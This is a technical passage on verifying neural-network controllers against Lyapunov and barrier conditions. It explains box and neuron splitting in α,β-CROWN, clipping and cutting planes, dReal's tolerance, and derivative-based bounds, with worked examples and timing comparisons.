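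The new algorithms do not make any controller easier to verify in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that OpenAI's method is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

### Counting the boxes

Verifiers can compute a lower bound for F on a box, but the bound is usually too loose on a large box, so they split it into smaller ones. If the bound is tight enough only on boxes of width h, and each of the n variables has a range of width W, then a uniform grid needs W/h intervals per variable. That makes (W/h)ⁿ boxes in total, a number that grows exponentially with n.

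With W = 2 and h = 0.1, two variables need 400 boxes. Six variables need 6.4 × 10⁷, which take about a minute to check at a million boxes a second. Twelve need 4.1 × 10¹⁵, which take about 130 years at the same rate. Claims about state estimators and contraction double the number of variables, which squares the number of boxes.

The required h depends on how far F stays above zero and how quickly it can change. Suppose that F is at least m everywhere and that its slope never exceeds K. The corners of a box are √n·h/2 from its centre, so F can fall at most K√n·h/2 below its value at the centre. If h < 2m/(K√n), this drop is less than m, and the value at the centre is enough to prove that F is positive on the whole box.

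A linear bound does better because it follows the slope of F at the centre, so its error comes only from curvature. If H limits how fast the slope can change, the lower bound is too low by at most Hnh²/4, so any h below 2√(m/(Hn)) is small enough. Halving the width h cuts this maximum error to a quarter. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) proved worst-case counts of these two forms for their own verifier in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*.

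The table applies both formulas with W = 2, m = 0.01, and K and H equal to 1.

| State variables | Boxes using the slope limit alone | Boxes using a linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁸ |
| 12 | 3.0 × 10³⁰ | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ |

At a million boxes a second, the linear bound reduces a six-variable check from infeasible to a few minutes, but a twelve-variable check remains out of reach. The margin m matters as much as the bound. If m falls by a factor of 100, the linear bound needs 10ⁿ times as many boxes, and the slope limit alone needs 100ⁿ times as many.

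### Why adaptive splitting does better

A uniform grid uses the same small boxes everywhere, although F may be close to zero in only a few places. An adaptive verifier starts with large boxes and splits only those it cannot yet decide. The version by Wei and colleagues halves each undecided box along its longest side. This general procedure of splitting, bounding and discarding is called branch-and-bound.

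The saving can be large near an equilibrium, where the margin shrinks to zero. In the one-variable example, V(x) = x² and V(x⁺) = 0.04x² when |x| ≤ 0.5. Suppose the verifier bounds the two terms of the decrease condition separately on an interval from a to b. The proof succeeds if 0.81a² ≥ 0.04b², so b can be up to 4.5 times a. If each interval is as wide as this allows, five cover the range from 0.001 to 0.5. A uniform grid would need 143, because every interval would have to be as narrow as the one nearest the equilibrium. No interval that starts at zero can pass, so the equilibrium still needs separate treatment.

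How much time adaptive splitting saves depends on where F is small. Most of the box needs few pieces if F is close to zero only around a few isolated points. But when F is close to zero along a surface, such as the edge of the certified set, small boxes must cover that surface. In n dimensions the surface has n − 1 dimensions, so covering it takes roughly (W/h)ⁿ⁻¹ boxes. For twelve variables and h = 0.1, this cuts the time from 130 years to about 6.5 years.

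Seeking the largest possible certified set makes the problem harder. At ρ = 2.7 in the example, the margin near the edge of the set is only about 0.016, and it shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 2.78. Choosing a slightly smaller ρ can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed for the proof.

### Network size and state dimension

More neurons and more state variables make verification harder in different ways. The 3-SAT construction doesn't separate these effects, because a longer formula adds both inputs and neurons. Sälzer and Lange showed that, for a network with linear specifications, the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs there are. With nonlinear dynamics, many state variables can make the problem hard even when the network is tiny.

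When a network has few inputs, most of the 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs never occur. With two inputs, each ReLU in a single hidden layer switches along a straight line, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions. Doubling the layer to 200 ReLUs raises that maximum only to 20,101. With 100 ReLUs, the maximum is 1.3 × 10⁹ regions for six inputs and 1.2 × 10¹⁵ for twelve.

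Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) analysed this trade-off in general in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each, the number of regions grows at most like n^(dL). If d and L are fixed, a verifier can therefore check every region in polynomial time. They also proved that, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory fails, d cannot be moved out of the exponent, so no algorithm runs in a fixed power of the network's size times a factor that depends only on d. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not by itself overturn that conjecture, but it does remove the support for their stronger claim that checking region by region is essentially optimal.

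Depth can make the problem hard even with one input. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so it folds the interval in half. Applying it k times gives 2ᵏ straight pieces, so 20 layers of two neurons each give about a million. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers can grow.

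Controllers are often small networks, so the state dimension tends to be the more serious obstacle, and the timings of Wei and colleagues fit this pattern. Their verifier checked the decrease condition for a two-variable pendulum in about 0.7 seconds with a two-layer Lyapunov network, and using four layers made almost no difference. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four variables, going from two layers to four increased the time from 13 to 78 seconds. For a robot arm with eight variables, the check took 9.5 hours with only two layers, nearly 50,000 times as long as for the pendulum at the same depth. The systems also differ in their dynamics and in the sets of states covered, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

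## How does α,β-CROWN prove the inequality?

To prove that F(x) > 0 for every state x in a box, α,β-CROWN looks for a linear function that lies below F throughout the box. The minimum of a linear function on a box is easy to calculate, because each variable takes its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and its upper limit if negative. If this minimum is positive, F is positive everywhere in the box. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones, where linear functions can follow F more closely, and repeats the method on each.

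CROWN is the underlying method for finding the linear function. The α stands for slopes that the verifier adjusts to raise the bound. The β stands for multipliers that let the verifier use the conditions that splitting adds.

### One graph for the whole closed loop

A computation graph breaks a formula into nodes that each perform one operation, such as an addition, a sine or a ReLU, and pass the result to the next node. In the graph for ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, four nodes in turn multiply x by 2, subtract 1, apply the ReLU and add 3.

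The user writes F as a program in PyTorch, a common neural network library, and α,β-CROWN works on the program's computation graph. For a discrete-time Lyapunov condition, the controller's nodes compute the action from the state x, and the dynamics nodes compute the next state x⁺ from x and the action. The nodes of the Lyapunov function V appear twice, once with x as input and once with x⁺, and the last few nodes combine the two values into the decrease condition.

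The verifier treats all these nodes alike, whether they come from a neural network or from the physics. The tutorial by Li and colleagues lists the supported operations, including division, powers, exponentials, square roots, trigonometric functions, tanh, maximum and minimum. If the dynamics contain an unsupported function, the user must first supply linear bounds for it.

In continuous time, the condition contains the gradient ∇V, so the graph needs nodes that compute it. α,β-CROWN works backward from V using the chain rule and adds nodes for the derivative of each operation. For example, the derivative of t = tanh(z) is 1 − t², so the new nodes square t and subtract the result from 1. The verifier bounds these nodes in the same way as the rest of the graph. Further nodes multiply the gradient by the dynamics to give V̇.

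### Linear bounds for single operations

A linear relaxation of an operation consists of one linear function below it and one above it, valid for a known range of inputs. Additions and multiplications by constants are already linear, so their relaxations are exact.

For ReLU(z) with z between l and u, there are three cases. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active throughout and ReLU(z) = z. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive and ReLU(z) = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable and the relaxation is exact. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the relaxation is

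αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the corner at zero, and its slope α is adjustable. It matches the ReLU for negative z when α = 0 and for positive z when α = 1.

The relaxation bounds a sine with chords and tangents. If the pendulum's angle θ is between 0 and 1, the curve bends downward, so the chord between its ends lies below it and any tangent lies above it. The chord is 0.841θ, and the tangent at 0.5 is 0.878θ + 0.041. The lines are at most 0.077 apart over this range. Splitting the range in half reduces the largest gap to 0.010 on the lower half and 0.023 on the upper half. When the range includes angles on both sides of zero, the curve bends both ways and both bounds are tangents.

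For a product xy, the bounds follow from a simple observation. Neither x − lₓ nor y − l_y can be negative, so their product can't be either. Expanding (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives

xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓl_y.

The other limits similarly give a second lower bound and two upper bounds, and the four bounds are called the McCormick envelopes. The error of the bound above is (x − lₓ)(y − l_y), which can be as large as the product of the two ranges' widths. If x and y both run from −1 to 1, the error reaches 4 at x = y = 1, although xy only varies between −1 and 1. The products in V̇ are therefore hard to bound tightly on a large box.

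### Working backward to one linear function

α,β-CROWN combines the relaxations by working backward from the output, replacing each operation with a linear function of its inputs, one node at a time, until only the state variables remain. To get a lower bound on F, it uses the lower line of a term's relaxation if the term's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative.

The one-variable system from the earlier sections shows the procedure. Written out, its next state is

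x⁺ = 1.2x − ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.5.

Take the box from 0 to 1. There x + 0.5 is always positive, so the verifier replaces ReLU(x + 0.5) with x + 0.5, and the expression becomes 0.2x + ReLU(x − 0.5). The input of the remaining ReLU runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Its upper line is 0.5x, and its lower line with α = 0 is zero. Therefore

0.2x ≤ x⁺ ≤ 0.7x,

which puts x⁺ between 0 and 0.7. That is exactly its true range.

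Interval arithmetic takes less computation and finds a separate range for every node. It gives −1.0 to 1.7 for the same x⁺ because it allows x to be 1 in one term and 0 in another. Working backward preserves every term's dependence on the same x, so terms can cancel.

The same steps prove that V(x) = x² decreases. With κ = 0.19, the quantity to bound is 0.81x² − (x⁺)². Take the half of the box from 0.5 to 1, where both ReLUs are active and x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.5 exactly. As x⁺ runs from 0.1 to 0.7, its square lies below the chord 0.8x⁺ − 0.07, which equals 0.96x − 0.47. The tangent of 0.81x² at x = 0.75 gives the lower bound 1.215x − 0.456. Subtracting the chord from the tangent gives

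0.81x² − (x⁺)² ≥ 0.255x + 0.014,

and the right side is at least 0.14 on this interval. One pass through the graph has therefore proved the condition for every state from 0.5 to 1. A single pass over the whole range from 0 to 1 would fail, because the margin is zero at the equilibrium.

Every relaxation requires the range of the node's inputs, which α,β-CROWN finds by applying the same backward procedure to the part of the graph that ends at that node. Each pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, so the verifier can run many passes.

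### Choosing the slope α

Consider F(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.3 on the box [−1, 1]. Its minimum is 0.3, at x = 0, so F > 0 on the whole box. The relaxation ReLU(x) ≥ αx gives F(x) ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.3, and the minimum of this line on the box is 0.3 − |α − 0.5|.

| Method | Lower bound as a function of x | Minimum on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | None | −0.2 |
| α = 0 | 0.3 − 0.5x | −0.2 |
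| α = 1 | 0.3 + 0.5x | −0.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Setting α to 0 or 1 matches the ReLU exactly on one side of zero, but the resulting linear bound has a nonzero slope and is negative at one end of the box. At α = 0.5 the slope is zero and the bound is exact.

The best slope depends on how the rest of the graph uses the neuron, so no fixed rule can always choose it. α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes of all unstable neurons by gradient ascent on the lower bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound even if the optimisation doesn't find the best slopes. In practice, a few steps are often enough. The developers' settings for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, reproduced in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, allow ten steps.

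### A gap that no slope can close

Now take H(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(2x), again on [−1, 1]. Since ReLU(2x) = 2·ReLU(x), the two ReLU terms cancel and H equals 0.1 everywhere. But the verifier relaxes each ReLU separately.

ReLU(x) has a positive coefficient, so it needs the lower line αx. ReLU(2x) has a negative coefficient, so it needs the upper line. Its input runs from −2 to 2, which makes that line x + 1. Substituting both gives

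H(x) ≥ 0.1 + αx − 0.5(x + 1) = (α − 0.5)x − 0.4.

The minimum on the box is −0.4 − |α − 0.5|, so no α gives a lower bound above −0.4. At x = 0 the relaxation allows ReLU(x) to be 0 while ReLU(2x) is 1, a combination that never occurs. The verifier has to split the problem or add information about how the two neurons are related to exclude this combination.

### Looking for a counterexample first

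Before attempting a proof, α,β-CROWN usually tries to refute the claim. It picks many starting states in the box and runs projected gradient descent on F from all of them at once. After each step, it moves any state that has left the box back to the nearest point inside. If it reaches a state where F ≤ 0, it returns "falsified" and stops.

In the earlier example, about a third of random starts missed the violation at ρ = 3, but the chance that 20 independent starts all miss it is less than one in a billion. On easy problems, the search therefore catches false claims quickly. The settings for the collision-avoidance networks use 10,000 restarts. The verifier also searches again within the smaller subproblems it creates later, where a violation that occupies a tiny part of the original box can be easier to find.

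If the search finds nothing, the verifier usually tries a single bounding pass over the whole box before it starts branch-and-bound.

### Splitting the box

For H, one split at x = 0 is enough. On [0, 1] both neurons are active, so H(x) = 0.1 + x − x = 0.1. On [−1, 0] both are inactive, so H(x) = 0.1. The relaxations are exact on each half, so the verifier proves the claim.

In general, α,β-CROWN runs branch-and-bound on a list of unproved subdomains, which at first contains only the whole box. It bounds a batch of subdomains at a time, splits in half any it cannot prove, and puts the halves back on the list. The proof is complete when the list is empty.

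The simplest rule cuts a subdomain across its longest side. A better one uses the linear bound a·x + b that the verifier has just computed, and cuts the variable i with the largest value of

|aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ).

The score for variable i is the amount by which the bound changes as that variable crosses its range. If the coefficients are 3 and 0.2 and the widths are 0.5 and 2, the scores are 1.5 and 0.4, so the rule cuts the narrower side. Even if the relaxations don't improve, this cut raises the minimum on one of the halves by 0.75, while cutting the longer side would raise it by only 0.2. Li and colleagues often prefer this rule but note that it does not always help. The score reflects how steep the bound is, but the looseness may come from a different variable.

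A Lyapunov specification also combines conditions with "and" and "or". α,β-CROWN rewrites it as a list of clauses that must all hold, where a clause holds if at least one of its alternatives does. For the pendulum in discrete time, there are five clauses with two alternatives each. One alternative is always V(x) ≥ ρ. The other is the decrease condition in one clause and one of the four limits on x⁺ in each of the remaining clauses. On each subdomain, the verifier bounds both alternatives and accepts a clause if either bound is positive.

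One alternative must therefore hold throughout the subdomain. If a subdomain straddles the edge of the certified set, V(x) ≥ ρ fails on part of it, so the decrease condition must hold on all of it, including the part outside the set. This adds to the computation needed when ρ is close to its largest possible value, because the decrease condition then fails just beyond the edge.

Graphics processors (GPUs) make such large searches practical. Bounding a subdomain consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and a GPU can perform the same multiplications for many subdomains in parallel. The collision-avoidance settings use batches of 1,000 subdomains, and Li and colleagues report that a GPU can process tens of thousands at once.

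The order in which the verifier takes subproblems from the list matters mainly when the claim is false, because the verifier can stop once it finds a counterexample, whereas a proof has to deal with every subproblem. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, prioritized the subproblems that seemed most likely to contain a counterexample, based on their bounds and how often the search had already split them. On image classifiers, this was up to 80 times faster than existing methods, and it helped most when the claim was false.

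### Splitting neurons and the role of β

The verifier can split on an unstable neuron instead of cutting the box. It treats the neuron as active in one subproblem and inactive in the other, and keeps the whole box in both.

In H, suppose the neuron ReLU(x) is active. It now equals x exactly, and the bound becomes

H(x) ≥ 0.1 + x − 0.5(x + 1) = 0.5x − 0.4.

The minimum on [−1, 1] is −0.9, which is worse than the −0.4 before the split. It is worse because the minimum over the whole box still includes the states with x < 0, which don't belong to this subproblem.

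β-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since x ≥ 0 in this subproblem, the term −βx is never positive there, and adding it keeps the bound valid:

H(x) ≥ (0.5 − β)x − 0.4 whenever x ≥ 0.

The minimum of the right side over the whole box is −0.4 − |0.5 − β|, which is −0.9 at β = 0 and −0.4 at β = 0.5. For negative x the extra term raises the line, possibly above H, but the bound remains valid because the subproblem excludes those states. Adding this term is an application of the method of Lagrange multipliers. As with α, every permitted value of β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can adjust α and β together by gradient ascent.

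The bound is still only −0.4 because ReLU(2x) remains unstable, so the verifier must also split on that neuron in both subproblems. With suitable values of β, all four resulting subproblems have the exact bound 0.1. Proving the inequality by splitting neurons therefore takes four subproblems, compared with two when splitting the box in half.

In this example the verifier could have cut the box at zero, because the neuron's input is x. In a real network, a first-layer neuron's input is a weighted sum of all the state variables, so the condition cuts the box along a slanted plane and what remains is not a box. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the boundary is usually also bent. The multiplier lets the verifier use these conditions while still minimising over a box.

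### When to split the box and when to split neurons

Splitting the box suits problems with few state variables. Each cut narrows the range of one state variable and of every node that depends on it, which tightens the relaxations of sines and products as well as ReLUs. Making the controller deeper adds no dimensions to cut. However, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as calculated in the previous section.

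Splitting neurons suits networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and splitting each value's range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. There may be far fewer unstable neurons, and the verifier often needs to split only some of them, although k unstable ReLUs lead to 2ᵏ subproblems in the worst case. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, also splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to its entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

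Splitting neurons is complete if ReLUs are the only nonlinear operations, because the best β gives the exact minimum once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU. MathWorks limits its claim of completeness for β-CROWN to such piecewise linear networks. In a pendulum's closed loop, the sine and the products remain nonlinear after the verifier has split every ReLU, so the lower bound can still fall short of the true minimum.

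Splitting the box works for all these functions because the relaxation errors shrink to zero as the pieces get smaller. If the minimum of F is positive, the bounds on small enough pieces will be positive too. If the minimum is negative, the violating states fill a region of nonzero volume, and a fine enough search will find one. But if the minimum is exactly zero, splitting may never finish, because the bounds can keep approaching zero without reaching it. A Lyapunov condition has this problem at the equilibrium, so users add a small tolerance or exclude a small region around it.

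### Splitting sines and products

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended neuron splitting to other functions. Its method, GenBaB, can split the input range of any nonlinear node, including a sine or a product. If a sine's input ranges from 0 to 1, one subproblem might cover inputs up to 0.6 and the other the rest. Multipliers incorporate these conditions into the bound, as β does for a ReLU.

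The obvious place to split a ReLU is zero, because it is linear on either side. A sine has no such point, and the middle of the range isn't always best. Between 0 and 1, for example, the sine bends more sharply near 1, so a split somewhat above the middle gives tighter lines overall. GenBaB chooses the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. It calculates these points in advance for many possible ranges and stores them in a table, so looking one up during verification takes almost no time.

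The verifier must also choose which node to split. GenBaB estimates how much splitting each candidate would raise the final bound, reusing linear bounds it has already computed instead of repeating the whole backward pass. If a value feeds several nonlinear operations, the estimate accounts for all of them, since splitting the value's range tightens the bounds on each one.

On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, GenBaB raised the share of verified test cases from 4% to 60%. Shi and colleagues also applied it to a power-grid problem whose graph contains both a neural network and the grid's nonlinear equations, a structure that control problems share. GenBaB matters more when there are many state variables, because with only a few, splitting the box already tightens the bounds on every sine and product.

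### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for every real input but excludes some impossible combinations of values that the relaxation allows. In H, y₁ is the output of ReLU(x) and y₂ is the output of ReLU(2x). The relaxation allowed y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1 at x = 0. The inequality y₂ ≤ 2y₁ holds for every real input and rules this combination out. With this inequality added, H = 0.1 + y₁ − 0.5y₂ is at least 0.1, so the verifier needs no split.

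Useful inequalities are hard to find in a network with thousands of neurons. BICCOS, a 2024 addition to α,β-CROWN, derives them from the search. Suppose the verifier has proved the claim for the subproblem in which one neuron is active and another is inactive. No counterexample can have that combination, so BICCOS adds an inequality that excludes it from the remaining subproblems. It also tries to drop unnecessary conditions from the combination, because a shorter combination excludes more cases.

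*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared β-CROWN with and without the BICCOS cuts on image classifiers. On one set of problems, of which at most 29 could be true, the cuts raised the number verified from 20 to 25. On a set based on CIFAR-100 images, they raised it only from 119 to 121. The cuts concern which neurons are active, so they suit neuron splitting. The paper's control experiments split the box and did not use the cuts.

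### Clip-and-Verify: discarding what is already proved

A bound that fails on a subdomain often proves the claim on part of it. For example, the slope α = 0 gives F(x) ≥ 0.3 − 0.5x. This lower bound falls to −0.2 on [−1, 1], so the proof fails. But the bound is positive for every x below 0.6, which is 80% of the box. The verifier only needs to recheck [0.6, 1], where the proof succeeds because the ReLU is active and F(x) = 0.5x + 0.3 is positive.

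Clip-and-Verify uses this leftover information in two ways. The first, relaxed clipping, shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all the unproved states. Suppose the bound is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 and both variables range from −1 to 1. A state remains unproved only if x₁ + x₂ ≤ −0.5. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ can be at most 0.5, and the same limit applies to x₂. The new square covers 56% of the original area, although the unproved states fill only 28%. A simple formula gives the new limits, so this step takes very little computation, but in many dimensions the box may fit the unproved region poorly.

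Complete clipping avoids this loss by using the slanted boundary directly. For each chosen neuron inside the network, it recalculates the lowest and highest possible input over only the unproved states. A tighter range gives a tighter relaxation and may make the neuron stable. With one linear condition, the method only has to choose a single multiplier, much like β, which it finds exactly by sorting a short list of numbers. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time and may not reach the best value, but the result is still sound.

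Zhou and colleagues compared this procedure with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, on a collision-avoidance problem. Their GPU version took 0.0028 seconds per call, while Gurobi took about 2.5 seconds even with a limit of ten iterations. The average errors were similar, at 0.00085 for the GPU version and 0.0007 for Gurobi.

Clipping also improves neuron splitting. Earlier versions usually computed the ranges inside the network only once, at the start, because updating them after every split took too much computation. That is why assuming ReLU(x) was active left ReLU(2x) unstable in H. With clipping, the condition x ≥ 0 shrinks the box to [0, 1]. The input of ReLU(2x) then runs from 0 to 2, so both neurons are active. The bound becomes 0.1, and the verifier no longer needs the second round of splits.

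### Why 96% fewer subproblems saved only 27% of the time

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three sets of competition problems for which α,β-CROWN splits the box. One set, lsnc, consists of Lyapunov conditions for neural controllers. The table compares α,β-CROWN without clipping to the version with complete clipping. Times are totals over the verified problems.

| Problem set | Subproblems without clipping | Subproblems with clipping | Time without clipping | Time with clipping |
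|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov conditions (lsnc) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 seconds | 84 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 seconds | 169 seconds |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 seconds | 2,846 seconds |

Both versions verified the same 40 Lyapunov problems. The number of subproblems fell by 96% but the time fell by only 27%, so the average time per subproblem rose from 0.8 to 16 microseconds. Zhou and colleagues do not break this time down, but their other measurements suggest two causes.

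Complete clipping takes more computation per subproblem because it recalculates ranges for many neurons before computing the final bound. On nn4sys, this increased the total time by 80%. Relaxed clipping, which takes much less computation per subproblem, removed only 39% of the subproblems there but cut the time by 24%. In a test on a small image classifier, clipping every unstable neuron instead of 20 per layer reduced the average number of subproblems from about 4,460 to 1,880 but nearly doubled the time.

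Start-up time also limits the saving. The easier ACAS Xu problems took about one second each with or without clipping, although clipping halved the number of subproblems. At the speeds measured on harder problems, the search would take only a few hundredths of a second, so nearly all of that second must be start-up work such as loading the network. If each of the 40 Lyapunov problems also has one second of start-up time, clipping could not have reduced 40 of the 115 seconds. The remaining time would have fallen from 75 to 44 seconds, or by about 40%.

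GPU batching may add to the effect. A GPU that can bound tens of thousands of subdomains at once takes almost as long on a half-empty batch as on a full one. After clipping, each Lyapunov problem averaged about 130,000 subproblems, few enough that many batches may have been partly empty.

On a much harder problem, verification with fewer subproblems did take less time. Zhou and colleagues set a three-day limit for checking a Lyapunov condition for a planar drone with six state variables. Without clipping, the verifier did not finish within the limit. It completed the proof in 58 hours with relaxed clipping, using 2.6 billion subproblems, and in 22 hours with complete clipping, using 1.1 billion. Start-up time is negligible in such long runs, and the time per subproblem was about the same for both kinds of clipping.

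The drone proof checks the decrease condition only where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001, a thin shell around the certified set. Together with the check at the faces of the box, this shows that trajectories cannot leave the set, but not that they converge to the equilibrium, as a full stability claim would require.

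## Which other tools check the same inequalities, and how do they compare?

α,β-CROWN accepts almost any formula built from common operations. Most of its rivals gain speed or precision by restricting the function F in the inequality F(x) > 0, for example to polynomials or to functions whose derivatives have known limits. The solver dReal restricts F very little, and control researchers have used it widely to check Lyapunov functions.

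### dReal and its tolerance

dReal, which Sicun Gao co-developed, is an SMT solver (short for satisfiability modulo theories). An SMT solver determines whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical formula. To prove that F(x) > 0, the user asks dReal for a state in the box with F(x) ≤ 0. If dReal establishes that no such state exists, the claim is true.

dReal alternates between shrinking the box of possible variable values and splitting it. If x lies between 0 and 1 and a violation would require x² ≤ 0.25, no violation can have x above 0.5, so dReal discards the upper half of the range. When no constraint shrinks the box any further, dReal splits it and continues with both parts. It computes ranges by interval arithmetic, which handles sines, exponentials and tanh as well as polynomials but often gives ranges wider than the true ones.

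The user also chooses a small tolerance δ, and dReal returns one of two answers. "Unsat" means that no state in the box has F(x) ≤ 0, which proves the claim. "δ-sat" means only that some state has F(x) ≤ δ, so it does not refute the claim. If the minimum of F is positive but no larger than δ, both answers are correct and dReal may return either. The tolerance ensures that dReal eventually finishes, even when the minimum is exactly zero and α,β-CROWN might keep splitting forever.

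The tolerance matters most near an equilibrium. In the one-variable example from the earlier sections, the margin in the decrease condition is 0.77x² near zero, so with δ = 0.001, the margin is smaller than δ wherever |x| is below 0.036. Unless the user excludes those states, dReal may return "δ-sat" for a valid Lyapunov function. FOSSIL and LyZNet, two programs that train Lyapunov functions and check them with dReal, exclude regions of radius about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² respectively, according to Yarbrough and colleagues.

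dReal slows down sharply as networks grow. Wei and colleagues trained Lyapunov functions for a pendulum, with 128 neurons in each hidden layer, and timed dReal on proving that they were positive. It took 0.06 seconds for a two-layer network, 55 seconds for three layers and more than an hour for four.

With a very small network, dReal can handle more state variables. FOSSIL's networks have about ten neurons that each square their input, so V is a polynomial. Yarbrough and colleagues ran FOSSIL on an epidemic model with no controller, in which each state variable is the infection level at one place. Training and checking together took 3 seconds with four variables and 112 seconds with five. With seven variables, four of five runs succeeded, in about 11 minutes. With eight, FOSSIL did not finish within an hour.

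### Linear bounds for barrier functions

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* replaces dReal's intervals with linear bounds. The barrier condition contains the gradient of a network, which by the chain rule is a product of matrices, one for each layer. The method bounds the entries of each matrix with linear functions, then multiplies the matrices from the last layer to the first, using McCormick envelopes to bound each product. It bounds the dynamics with a tangent plane and a proven limit on the error. Combining these bounds gives a linear lower bound on the whole condition.

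The method divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) instead of boxes. If a simplex is too large for a conclusive bound, the method cuts it across its longest edge. That edge may run diagonally, which helps when the condition depends on several variables jointly. However, the standard way of cutting an n-dimensional box into simplices produces n! pieces, which is 24 for four variables and 40,320 for eight, before any refinement.

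The paper compares its new method with dReal on the same tanh networks. On two problems, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820. dReal timed out on two others, which the new method verified in 25 and 145 seconds. The larger of these two networks had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. Two further problems involved checking whether a safe action exists at every state, and the paper gives no dReal result for them. The new method took 6 seconds on one and 36 minutes on the other, where it examined about 3 million simplices.

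Using identical networks isolates the effect of the verification method but puts dReal at a disadvantage. These networks are many times larger than the ones FOSSIL trains, and someone planning to use dReal would choose a smaller network if one worked. The paper leaves α,β-CROWN out of the comparison, although α,β-CROWN also supports tanh and can bound gradients.

### Bounds from derivatives

Wei and colleagues bound F on a box using its value and first two derivatives at the centre, plus a limit T on its third derivative. The uncertainty at a distance r from the centre is then Tr³/6. In the earlier box counts, it was Kr with only a slope limit K, and Hr²/2 with a linear bound. For one variable, with r = 0.1 and K = H = T = 1, the uncertainty is 0.1 with the slope limit, 0.005 with the linear bound and 0.00017 with Wei and colleagues' bound.

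Good bounds on a network's derivatives are hard to find. Wei and colleagues get formulas for these bounds by building their Lyapunov functions from layers that, apart from a fixed overall scale, never increase the distance between two inputs. The bound on the second derivative grows in proportion to the number of layers, and the bound on the third grows roughly with the square of that number. For ordinary networks, the bound on the second derivative grows much faster. The Lyapunov function must have three continuous derivatives, but the controller can be a ReLU network because the method needs only a bound on how quickly the controller's output changes.

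On the easiest problems, calculating the extra derivatives takes longer than it saves. For the two-variable pendulum, the decrease check took 0.17 seconds with slope limits alone and 0.71 seconds with the higher-order bounds. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four variables, the check did not finish within four hours with slope limits alone but took 13 seconds with the higher-order bounds.

Wei and colleagues also ran dReal and α,β-CROWN on the same functions. The table gives times for checking the decrease condition with two-layer Lyapunov networks. Every system has a neural controller and a bounded disturbance. "NaN" means "not a number", an invalid result in computer arithmetic.

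| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Derivative bounds, CPU | Derivative bounds, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 989 s, in two of four runs | 4.4 s | 0.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 3.8 s | NaN | 1.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 107 s, in one of four runs | NaN | 1.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Over 4 h | NaN | 89 s | 13 s |
| Planar drone | 6 | Over 6 h | NaN | 1.9 h | 8.4 min |
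| Robot arm | 8 | Over 12 h | Internal error | Over 12 h | 9.5 h |

On the cart and pole, the derivative method took 89 seconds on a CPU, while dReal, which also runs on the CPU, was still running after four hours. The method's advantage over dReal therefore does not come only from the GPU.

The comparison with α,β-CROWN is much weaker evidence. α,β-CROWN crashed or produced invalid numbers on five of the six systems, so we can't tell from the experiment how long its search would take. Wei and colleagues do not explain the failures or report trying a different formulation. Zhou and colleagues did use α,β-CROWN to complete a proof for a drone with six variables, which took 22 hours. They used a different controller and Lyapunov function and checked only a thin shell, so that time is not comparable with the 8.4 minutes here.

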